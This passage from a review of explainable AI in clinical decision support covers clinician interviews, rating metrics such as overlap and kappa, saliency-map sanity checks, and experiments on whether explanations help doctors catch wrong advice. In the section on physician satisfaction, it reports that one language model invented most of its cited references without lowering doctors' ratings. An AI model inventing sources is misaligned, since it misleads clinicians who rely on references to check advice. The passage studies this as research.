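The clinicians did not mind the disagreement as long as the warning was accurate, but a clinician who receives a warning at the bedside does not yet know whether it is accurate. Both warnings in the study were correct, so the study could not show what happens when a false warning comes with one odd list and one convincing list. The study also treated the vital sign that set off the alarm as the right answer for an explanation. That is a reasonable test of whether the explanation fits the patient's later course. However, a model that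 predicts trouble hours ahead may have relied on a different sign that changed earlier, in which case the list that looked wrong could have been more faithful to the model.

### Reading time and the next step

Clinicians in both countries wanted explanations they could read quickly. Half of the Australian group asked for short, simple explanations they could choose to open. In Germany, seven interviewees complained that the counterfactual table took too long to read, and six at first mistook its three alternative scenarios for measurements of one patient over time. One cardiologist had to ask what a SHAP value was, but most interviewees found the SHAP chart intuitive after a brief explanation.

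Doctors may have liked the SHAP chart as much for its format as for the method behind it. The SHAP values appeared in a coloured bar chart, the counterfactuals in a table of numbers, and the Anchors rule as text. One cardiologist who praised the chart said that "visualization beats text". The counterfactuals might have done better as a bar chart, and the SHAP values worse as a table, so the ranking is weak evidence about which calculation doctors prefer. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* also notes that researchers still do not know which types of explanation clinicians value most.

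Professionals also want an explanation to help them decide what to do next. Ten of the 14 Australian clinicians preferred information they could act on, such as a trend in blood pressure, to routine facts such as the length of a patient's stay. A senior nurse observed that staff already know a long stay raises the risk of complications. One German cardiologist found a risk of 83% uninformative on its own. If the risk had increased tenfold, the cardiologist would know to call the patient at once or adjust the treatment.

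Explanations that suggest actions could also do harm. Some of the German interviewees thought that counterfactuals could show which treatments to pursue, but others saw danger in reading them this way. A doctor cannot lower NT-proBNP directly, and one cardiologist feared that a scenario with higher haemoglobin might lead someone to order an unnecessary blood transfusion. The same cardiologist dismissed a sodium level of 155 as incompatible with life. Patients can survive such a level, but no doctor would aim for it.

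The same objection applies to the SHAP chart, though nobody in the published interviews raised it. One cardiologist would have used the chart when choosing drug doses and looking for anaemia. Looking for anaemia is fairly harmless, but the chart only shows what moved the model's prediction, not what would happen if a doctor changed the dose. Haas and colleagues trained the model on only 173 sets of blood results to produce examples for the interviews, and they state that it is not fit for clinical use.

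### Known limits of the system

Some of the information professionals ask for is unrelated to the reasons for a particular piece of advice. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews conducted in 2024 with eight hospital clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Each participant saw three standard ways of describing a model, including a one-page summary based on the fact boxes for medicines. No single format satisfied the participants. Most wanted, above all, to know which patients' data the model was trained on, so that a clinician could judge whether their own patient was similar enough.

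Mingels and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without this information. The Dutch tool INFLUENCE estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed curative treatment. When other researchers used it to guide the choice of first treatment, for which it was not designed, its recommendations were inadequate. A list of the most important factors for each patient would probably not have exposed the mistake, because the factors could all have looked sensible.

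The participants also wanted measures of accuracy that were useful in practice. Developers often report the area under the curve, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. A doctor deciding whether to act on an alert needs to know how often such alerts are false, which the area under the curve does not measure. Six of the Australian clinicians wanted the system to show how certain it was and where it might be biased. The Danish psychologists already had a plot of the model's uncertainty, whose shape showed how widely its estimates were spread. They liked it because it matched their experience that many cases are ambiguous.

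*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed the Dutch interviews and found that clinicians and AI experts had different priorities. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on the output within their existing routines, and valued a system that gave them new information about the patient in front of them. The experts cared more about technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians learned about systems by experimenting with them. They largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, though they reported little legal or organisational support when something went wrong.

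The contrast is plausible, but the group of experts was small and mixed. Only three of the eight specialised in AI for medical imaging, while the others managed the introduction of new technology or worked on data systems. The clinicians may not be typical either. The researchers invited 26, and eight declined for lack of time, so the study probably missed some of those with the least patience for long explanations.

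### Checking a judgement and learning to make one

Experts and trainees appear to want different things from the same AI system. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States at their workplaces about AI systems they used regularly. Six were doctors, five worked in banking and five had jobs in which software scheduled work or recommended decisions. The experienced doctors wanted brief signals that would quickly support or challenge a judgement they had already made. A 46-year-old radiologist wanted a bleeding-detection program to warn him when the thickness or angle of the scan's slices might make its results less reliable. Several doctors also wanted to know which other diagnoses the system had ruled out.

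Less experienced doctors needed fuller reasons so they could learn how to work through a case. An acute care physician recalled that the tools were too opaque to help her during training, so she learned to use them only after developing her own judgement in other ways. The radiologist complained that current systems show everyone the same explanation.

Rahman and colleagues report a similar division between junior and senior staff, but only two of their 14 interviewees linked the need for explanations to experience, and one of them was a senior nurse talking about her juniors. *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026) surveyed junior clinicians directly. Its 14 participants in Bangladesh, all with less than five years' experience, compared explanations of a program that assesses risk in pregnancy. In 30 of 42 responses, they preferred an explanation that combined methods. The paper reports a highly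 significant statistical test, but each clinician gave three responses, so the responses were not independent. The survey also included no senior clinicians, so it cannot show that the preference comes from inexperience.

Another difficulty is that an explanation describes the model rather than teaching medicine. A trainee could easily mistake the white cell entry on the sepsis screen for a fact about sepsis, while an experienced doctor would probably question it. So the people who most want to learn from explanations are less able to notice when one is misleading.

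### Reasons to pass on to someone else

Bank employees often need an explanation so that they can give it to someone else. The five whom Lee and colleagues interviewed worked with software that approved or refused loans, so they were not receiving advice in the usual sense, but they still had to explain the result. A loan officer described two friends in very similar circumstances, only one of whom got a loan. He could only apologize to the other. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. Their experience suggested that the software had missed this context, but they had few ways to record an exception or change the recommendation.

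These workers wanted to know what the customer could change to get a different result, which is what Wachter and colleagues intended counterfactuals to show. Patients may also like counterfactuals more than doctors do. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on a study that used clinical scenarios, says that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but that the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals than the physicians were. Neither SHAP nor an ordinary counterfactual can provide the causal explanations that both groups valued.

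Doctors have to answer to others as well. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians about the errors they expected from medical AI and how those errors could affect them legally. They note that physicians feel ethically, professionally and legally responsible for what happens to their patients. A doctor with this concern may want a reason that will still look sound in the patient's record a year later, even if it did not affect the decision. One junior doctor in the Australian study thought AI output could also serve as a "bargaining chip" between clinical teams, because colleagues trust data in black and white more than someone's intuition.

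Lee and colleagues found that employees whose work was directed by software wanted to understand its decisions over weeks. A crew member at a multinational chain wondered why the scheduling program always put the same colleague at the bar, and suspected that it favoured faster workers. An explanation of a single shift could not have answered that question. A recruiting director said that people usually followed the software's recommendation because anyone who chose differently had to defend the choice to the team. An explanation can help people in that position only if their organisation allows them to disagree with the software.

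### Preferences and better decisions

People can report accurately that they found an explanation clear, but they can't easily tell whether it improved their decisions. Eleven of the 15 interviewees in Germany said the SHAP chart helped them in some way to judge when to trust the model. They had seen only one prediction for one patient, so none of them could find out whether the chart would help them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

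Questionnaires have the same weakness. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects the questions that researchers have asked users, including whether they are satisfied with the explanations, whether they find the explanations too long, and whether the system makes them more effective at managing their patients' risks. Even the answer to the last question is an opinion about performance, and a doctor who has become more confident without becoming more accurate could sincerely agree.

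Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 physicians about explanations and also showed them some false diagnoses. 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. They rated a written report combined with a box drawn around the suspicious area best for clarity, completeness, speed and applicability. Yet across all the explanations tested, half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses. This does not prove that the explanations misled them, because some might have believed the same diagnoses without any explanation. To find out, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without explanations. Experiments that include deliberately wrong explanations measure the gap between preference and performance more directly.

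## Rating studies: scoring explanations against expert knowledge

Interviews show what professionals like and dislike about explanations, but rating studies make explanations easier to compare by putting numbers on these judgements. Researchers either ask experts to score an explanation or check whether it includes the factors the experts would have chosen themselves. Both approaches mainly measure plausibility, although experts who know the case can sometimes judge factual correctness too.

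### How researchers collect the scores

The most common tool is an agreement scale. The expert reads a statement, such as "This explanation is clear", and picks a number, often from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. Two doctors with the same opinion may pick different numbers if one rarely gives a 5. An expert may also give an explanation a low rating because the advice that came with it looks wrong.

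Experts may also favour or distrust a text because they know a machine wrote it, so researchers hide the source in a blinded comparison. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, clinicians rated answers to questions about radiation therapy without knowing whether a fellow specialist or a language model had written them. Blinding works only if the versions look alike, so it is little help in comparing a bar chart with a decision tree. Researchers can still randomise the order so that no format always benefits from coming first.

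Another approach is to ask experts for their own judgment before they see the model's explanation. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, 39 nurses and physicians reviewed five patients whom a model had placed at high risk of getting worse. For each patient, they ranked the five most important factors from a table of 13. They then saw three explanations, one at a time, and could revise their ranking after each. On average, they changed the rank of 0.81 factors after a feature attribution, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual. These changes are small, perhaps partly because the form was prefilled with their previous answers, so keeping them took no effort. But they show why researchers who want an independent standard have to collect experts' rankings before showing them explanations.

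### Overlap with the experts' factors

Once an expert has chosen some factors, researchers can count how many of them appear among the explanation's top *N*:

$$\text{overlap at } N = \frac{|E \cap T_N|}{|E|}$$

Here *E* is the set of factors that the expert chose, and *T<sub>N</sub>* is the set of *N* factors that the explanation ranks highest. Suppose an invented sepsis model uses 20 factors, and its explanation for one patient ranks breathing rate first, followed by platelet count, blood pressure, age and temperature. Two doctors have each named four factors:

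| | Factors chosen | Found in the top five | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | Breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature, lactate | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Doctor B | Breathing rate, lactate, heart rate, confusion | 1 of 4 | 25% |

Five factors drawn at random from the 20 would include each chosen factor with probability 5/20, so the expected overlap is 25%. The explanation is good by Doctor A's standard but no better than chance by Doctor B's. The result also depends on *N*. With a top ten instead of a top five, the expected overlap of a random list rises to 50%, so an overlap is hard to interpret without knowing the number of factors and the length of the list.

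The measure ignores direction, so if Doctor A had chosen the white cell count, the odd entry on the sepsis screen would count as a success. Grading each factor's direction and size, as in the Shanghai insulin study, avoids this problem.

A related measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared factors by the number of distinct factors across both lists. Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026), in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, used it to compare two models that classify whether a patient's diabetes is in remission after weight-loss surgery. The models' top-five lists shared four factors and contained six distinct factors in all, which gives 4/6, or 0.67. This score measures how closely the two models agree, not whether either list would satisfy a doctor.

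### Agreement between raters

Doctors A and B shared only two of their four factors, so each would score 50% by the other's standard. Before researchers blame an explanation for disagreeing with experts, they need to know how far the experts agree with each other. Simple percentages exaggerate this, because two people who both approve of nearly everything will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

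$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The term *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed share of agreement, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share to expect if each rater kept the same overall habits but judged at random. Suppose two doctors accept or reject 50 explanations:

| | Doctor B accepts | Doctor B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A accepts** | 35 | 5 |
| **Doctor A rejects** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 40 of the 50, so *p<sub>o</sub>* is 0.80. Each accepts 80% of the explanations, so by chance they would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes *p<sub>e</sub>* 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no more agreement than chance. For scales with several steps, researchers use a weighted kappa, which treats ratings of 5 and 6 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 6.

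If each doctor had accepted only half of the explanations, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. A low kappa can therefore mean that raters disagree or that nearly everything received a similar score, and readers need to see the spread of the scores to tell which. *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness*, in which ten rheumatologists scored answers about pregnancy and rheumatic disease, discusses the distribution of the scores alongside its low agreement figures.

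### SHAP and AraucanaXAI

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) used these measures at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. They asked five emergency doctors and five infectious disease specialists to rate explanations of whether a COVID-19 patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. Each clinician saw three explanations, in random order, for each of ten real patients from the hospital.

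The first explanation was a SHAP chart. The second came from AraucanaXAI, which generates artificial patients similar to the real one and fits a small decision tree to the model's output for them. The branch that matches the real patient can be read as a series of if-then rules. Both explained the same complex model. The third was a Bayesian network, a separate, simpler model that links the factors by probabilities and needs no added explanation method.

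The clinicians rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on two statements, one about whether it was intuitively easy to grasp (understandability) and one about whether it helped them make a proper decision about the patient (actionability). SHAP scored highest on both and the Bayesian network lowest. The infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP for 72% of their cases. The emergency doctors were more divided, with 44% for SHAP and 36% for AraucanaXAI. One emergency doctor said that AraucanaXAI's decision trees resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use.

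Ratings of understandability and actionability tended to rise together. This could mean that clear explanations are more helpful, or that clinicians who like an explanation rate it highly on both. AraucanaXAI was a partial exception because its two ratings were almost unrelated among emergency doctors, who could apparently find a tree clear without finding it helpful.

Two clinicians independently rated each patient's explanations. No pair reached a weighted kappa of 0.4, the threshold Bergomi and colleagues use for moderate agreement, on any of the three methods. These figures are rough because each pair shared only ten patients. Each pair consisted of one emergency doctor and one infectious disease specialist, so the study cannot separate differences between specialties from differences between individuals.

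The clinicians who gave these ratings also often agreed with wrong advice. Half of the predictions were wrong, meaning they differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic. The clinicians knew the set included errors, yet they agreed with the predictions 86% of the time on average. Of their 100 judgements, 50 concerned right predictions, so even if they agreed with all of those, they must also have agreed with wrong predictions at least 36 times out of 50.

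Bergomi and colleagues see a risk of automation bias. Their result shows that clinicians can rate explanations as clear and helpful while accepting most of the wrong advice that comes with them. It does not show that the explanations caused the agreement, because the study did not record what the clinicians thought before seeing the prediction and had no comparison without explanations. The wrong cases also seem to have been harder, and a borderline patient might reasonably be judged either way.

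### No single expert standard

When experts agree this little, an average score can describe an opinion that nobody holds. If half the clinicians give a decision tree a 6 and half give it a 2, the mean of 4 suggests a mediocre explanation, even though the tree suits one group and not the other. Reporting scores by specialty would reveal the split, but panels are rarely large enough. With five doctors in each specialty, one person with unusual scores can create a difference between specialties.

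Disagreement between experts also limits how high any explanation can score. A list that matched Doctor A's perfectly would still score only 50% against Doctor B's. A fair test therefore compares the machine's overlap with an expert to the overlap between two experts. Combining everyone's choices into a single list is less fair, because a factor that one doctor would defend counts as an error if colleagues left it out.

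Raters agree far more on some questions than on others. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, a study of language-model answers to medical questions, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) had two researchers check whether a reference matched the text that cited it and was relevant to the patient's problem. Both researchers checked a tenth of the references, and their agreement on these had a kappa of 0.91. They had written criteria and only two possible answers. Whether an explanation is intuitive depends much more on personal taste, so modest agreement on such questions is not a sign of careless raters.

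### Small panels

Many papers that introduce a new medical model add a short survey of clinicians as evidence that its explanations work. Algeffari and colleagues had five clinicians at one institution rate SHAP explanations on seven statements, with mean scores between 3.60 and 4.60 out of 5. The highest mean came from three 5s and two 4s, so changing one 5 to a 1 would have lowered it to 3.80. Algeffari and colleagues describe the survey as a source of hypotheses.

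The clinicians gave that top score for how well the leading factors, including weight regain and the blood sugar measure HbA1c, fitted their experience. But a current HbA1c below 6.5% is part of the definition of remission, so this value will be important in any model that receives it. Algeffari and colleagues acknowledge that its importance may be close to circular. The explanation is therefore plausible partly because the model was given information that helps define the outcome. One endocrinologist on the panel also warned that clinicians without training in data science might mistake the size of a SHAP value for the size of a clinical effect.

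Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, surveyed 12 cardiologists about written reports on heartbeats, which a language model had produced from SHAP values. Eleven agreed that the report increased their trust. The 95% confidence interval is 61.5% to 99.8%, so the result is compatible with anything from a modest majority to nearly all cardiologists agreeing. Both published examples accompany correct readings, and the survey doesn't show whether the reports would increase trust just as much when the reading is wrong.

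These surveys are fairly typical. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI advice on medical images. The median study had 10 clinicians. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, partly because they automatically gave that rating to any study with fewer than 10 clinicians.

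Most studies that measured understanding or trust reported improvements. Only 11 of the 51 studies considered safety, such as whether clinicians accepted wrong advice, and only six of those measured it directly. Two of the six found a benefit, two found harm, and the other two found mixed results or no effect. Ratings of understanding can also be too high. In one of the better studies in the review, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six kinds of AI output.

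### Satisfaction and invented references

Ben Shitrit and colleagues tested whether doctors' satisfaction is a good guide to quality. Their study in *PLOS Digital Health* involved five physicians at Soroka University Medical Center in Israel. In the first stage, each physician asked three systems five difficult questions about real patients. The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and OpenEvidence, a product designed for medicine. In the second stage, each physician submitted five new questions and received four answers to each: three from the same systems and one from a human researcher who had searched the literature by hand. The four answers were similar in layout, length and style, and the physicians did not know the source of each.

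Median satisfaction with the systems' answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages. In the blinded stage, the physicians rated the human answers somewhat higher for reliability, new information and clarity, but the difference in overall scores was not statistically significant.

The researchers also checked the 1,344 references that the three systems gave and found that 78% existed. OpenEvidence invented none, but 65% of o1's references did not exist, and the physicians were no less satisfied with o1's answers. Across all three systems, satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to the quality of the references.

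This is not evidence that the physicians liked bad medical advice, because Ben Shitrit and colleagues did not measure clinical accuracy, and an answer can recommend the right treatment while citing a paper that doesn't exist. The physicians may have judged the recommendations, which they knew a lot about, without looking up the references. None of the eight statements they rated mentioned references. With only five physicians, the study also can't establish how common this is.

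Even so, references are supposed to let a doctor check an answer. A hospital that chose among these systems by satisfaction ratings alone would not have noticed that most of one system's references were made up. Newer models may invent fewer references, but satisfaction ratings would be no better at revealing those that remain.

### Why a high rating does not show faithfulness

Anyone with access to a library can check references, but they can't check faithfulness that way, and raters can even give unfaithful explanations higher scores. For the network that relied on the letter "R", radiologists would score a heat map highlighting the lung much higher than a faithful one highlighting the letter.

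A figure reported as fidelity also does not always show how accurately an explanation reflects the model. Bergomi and colleagues report that SHAP agreed with the complex model's output in all 50 cases and AraucanaXAI did in 48. SHAP contributions add up to the output by design, so a perfect result was close to guaranteed and does not show that SHAP divided the credit among the factors correctly.

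Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two ways to test heat maps without relying on anyone's opinion of them. In the first, they replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A heat map that reflects what the network has learned should change completely. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to memorise the shuffled labels. This network learns no real connection between images and labels, so its heat maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

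Guided Backpropagation traces the output back to individual pixels and discards negative signals. Its maps did not change as the researchers destroyed the network's weights, and neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines that method with Grad-CAM. Plain Grad-CAM passed both tests.

Some other methods gave results that could mislead a viewer. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies its result by the picture itself. But the map's values for which pixels counted for the answer and which against it soon bore no relation to the original ones.

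Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed maps to those of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs neither a trained model nor training data. Outlines look sensible because they follow the objects that people care about. A doctor could approve of a map that traced a tumour's border without realising that an untrained network would have produced the same one. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, notes that methods that failed these tests had done well on other measures of quality.

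A failure on these tests may reflect the choice of images as well as the method. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight it, because there is nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes experiments with pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed when tested on these pictures. Passing doesn't prove that a method's maps are accurate, however, since a map can depend on the network's weights and still misrepresent how the network uses the image.

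### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

Another line of research compares heat maps with regions that radiologists have marked. One measure, the hit rate, is the share of maps whose hottest point falls inside the radiologist's outline. Another is the Jaccard index applied to areas, which image researchers call intersection over union. If the outline covers 10 squares of a grid, the highlighted patch covers 20, and they share 8, the score is 8 / (10 + 20 − 8), or 0.36. The same map would still count as a hit if its hottest point fell inside the outline.

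*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), by Saporta, Gui and colleagues, compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists in this way. According to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*, all seven located ten common abnormalities less well than the radiologists did. For Grad-CAM, the gap was widest for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes, as one would expect from a method that stretches a coarse grid over the image. Grad-CAM located abnormalities better when the model was more confident. Saporta and colleagues concluded that the methods were not yet reliable enough to explain AI advice on medical images.

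This comparison includes the human benchmark that many rating studies lack, but it still measures agreement with experts. A poor score can mean that the map misrepresents the model, or that it accurately shows a model relying on the wrong part of the image. The faithful map of the letter "R", for example, would score zero. Later researchers still use outlines as the standard. *MedicalPatchNet* uses the same marked X-rays to test a network designed to need no separate explanation method. *Saliency-Bench*, a collection of marked images for testing heat maps, describes a good map as one that highlights what influenced the model and also matches human reasoning, which is impossible when the model reasons differently from a person.

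In one study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, ten radiologists gave heat maps for prostate scans low ratings for trust, clarity and usefulness, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. The radiologists could see that the location was wrong, but not whether the map or the model was at fault.

*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* shows that a map can look clear yet highlight parts of an image that influence the network's prediction less than parts chosen at random. Researchers kept only the parts of a chest X-ray that a map ranked highest, gradually restored the rest, and recorded how strongly the network predicted the diagnosis at each stage. A higher score means that the highlighted parts had more influence. The maps from Grad-CAM and three similar-looking methods were the most focused and understandable, but they scored between 0.49 and 0.61, compared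 with 0.68 for parts chosen at random.

The tidy maps may have missed what the network relied on, or the test may be flawed, because an X-ray with most of its content removed is unlike anything in the network's training data. The researchers lean towards the second explanation and advise caution with the test. More ratings from radiologists would not settle the question, since the tidy maps would look better to them in either case.

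## Experiments comparing advice with and without an explanation

Experiments can show whether an explanation changes professionals' decisions, especially whether it helps them catch wrong advice. Professionals need less of this help the better they are at catching wrong advice on their own.

### Catching wrong advice without an explanation

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 223 physicians, who saw AI advice without an explanation. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were wrong. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with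 the drug and 20% without it, regardless of their label.

The 105 physicians in this experiment gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones, then rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The right answer for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" ones. In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the right rating was zero. The physicians still gave the drug to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47.

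Physicians who followed the labels saw less evidence that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician treated 27 of the 30 "high" patients, which left too few untreated to show how such patients fare without the drug. A lack of evidence doesn't explain the second experiment as easily, because the average physician left 19 of the 30 "low" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered without the drug.

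Vinas and colleagues also consider the possibility that some deference was reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, and their training encourages them to follow established classifications. The experiments had no group that saw labels from a human expert, so they do not show that AI labels are more persuasive than a human expert's.

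Physicians also miss wrong advice in fields they know well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Training in AI does not fully protect physicians either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that among 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course, those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors reasoned worse than the others.

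Physicians would have made some of these mistakes without the AI, because some cases lead physicians and programs to the same wrong diagnosis. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a program suggested a diagnosis in every consultation, but only some physicians could see it. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for those who could not see it. The difference could be due to chance.

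### Adding a heat map to the same advice

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers give two groups of professionals the same cases and the same AI advice, but show only one group the explanation. If participants are randomly assigned to the groups, a difference in their decisions that is too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the explanation. Comparing professionals who use AI with those who don't would not isolate this effect, because any difference could come from the advice itself.

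Researchers then analyzed the results separately for correct and incorrect advice, because an overall average can hide a gain in one case and a loss in the other.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) compared AI advice with and without an explanation in two professions. Workers at a Siemens factory each inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects, and 113 radiologists in the United States each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone received an AI score from 0 to 100, and some also received a heat map as an explanation.

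| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers followed right advice | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers overruled wrong advice | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists followed right advice | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists overruled wrong advice | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heat maps helped the factory workers both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. Radiologists with heat maps followed right advice more often but overruled wrong advice less often. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on X-rays with lesions and on X-rays without, was still higher, at 83.8% compared with 79.1% for radiologists without heat maps. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

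The results may differ because the factory workers could check the highlighted component against a picture of a faultless product and see whether it was missing or wrong. This is close to the situation in which Fok and Weld expect explanations to help. A radiologist shown a highlighted patch of lung still has to judge whether a faint shadow is a lesion. However, Senoner and colleagues did not vary how easy the advice was to check, and the two tasks differed in other ways. For example, the factory's AI had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on its own, compared with 82.2% for the X-ray system.

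### Medical students and written rationales

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student answered 15 exam questions about which of five drugs to prescribe. For each question, students divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right, saw advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. The experiment randomly varied whether the advice came with a written rationale. Students earned more money when they put more points on the right drug. GPT-4o was right on 73% of the questions, while the students got 62% right on a separate set that they answered alone.

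This study measured accuracy as the share of points students put on the right drug. When the advice was right, students averaged 87.4% without a rationale and 93.7% with one, a gain of 6.3 percentage points. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy was 14.3% without a rationale and 9.4% with one, a loss of 4.9 percentage points.

An undated draft about the same experiment, *AI Transparency Paradox* by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6 in its abstract, but 6.3 and 4.9 in its main table. The draft appears to be the earlier version, because it still contains an unfinished table reference, while the other version cites a website as it stood in late November 2025. The later version uses 6.3 and 4.9 throughout.

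In the draft, students whose first answer was right put 80% of their points on the right drug before they saw any advice. That share fell to 36% after wrong advice without a rationale and to 21% after wrong advice with one. The rationale therefore accounted for about a quarter of the fall to 21%, and the wrong advice alone accounted for the rest.

Khanna and colleagues also tested whether students would be more careful if the advice expressed uncertainty. Some saw a single recommended drug, others the top two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the advice was wrong, adding a rationale lowered performance by 3.1 points in the single-drug format and 6.6 points in the probability format. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make the harm worse. This is true of the harm added by the rationale, but it would be a poor reason to hide the probabilities. Students who saw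 wrong advice with both probabilities and a rationale put 11.6% of their points on the right drug, slightly more than the 10.4% among students who saw a single drug and no rationale.

### When the gain outweighs the loss

The net effect of an explanation on accuracy depends on how often the advice is right:

$$N = p\,G - (1-p)\,L$$

Here *p* is the share of advice that is right, *G* is the gain in accuracy when it is right, and *L* is the loss when it is wrong. For the medical students,

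$$N = 0.73 \times 6.3 - 0.27 \times 4.9 = 4.6 - 1.3 = 3.3 \text{ percentage points.}$$

Setting *N* to zero gives the AI accuracy at which the sign changes:

$$p^* = \frac{L}{G+L} = \frac{4.9}{6.3+4.9} \approx 0.44.$$

If the AI were right less than 44% of the time, the rationales would lower the students' accuracy overall. An AI that poor would be less accurate than the students, so nobody should consult it. For the radiologists in the heat-map experiment, who gained 9.7 points when the AI was right and lost 6.9 when it was wrong, the same calculation gives a threshold of 42%.

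The threshold could be anywhere from 19% to 62%, based on the extremes of the 95% confidence intervals for the students' gain (4.9 to 7.7 points) and loss (1.8 to 8.0 points). The formula assumes that the gain and loss don't change with the AI's accuracy, but people who often see an AI fail may become more careful.

It also counts every error equally. In medicine, an error that an explanation causes may be more serious than one it prevents, for example if a doctor sends home a patient with sepsis. At 73% accuracy, the students' net effect would become negative if the errors the rationales caused were more than about 3.5 times as harmful as those they prevented.

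The students' average also conceals two very different situations:

| Student's first answer | Gain when the advice was right | Loss when the advice was wrong | AI accuracy at which the sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.6 points | 14.4 points | 96% |
| Wrong | 13.9 points | 1.3 points | 9% |

Students whose first answer was right gained only about 0.6 points from a rationale that supported it, but lost about 14.4 points from one that argued against it. The AI was right more often than usual in these cases, because questions that are easy for students tend to be easy for the AI. The published averages imply a rate of about 84%, below the 96% needed for the gains to offset the losses. The net effect was therefore a loss of about 1.8 points (0.84 × 0.6 − 0.16 × 14.4). A similar estimate for students whose first answer was wrong gives a net gain of about 8 points.

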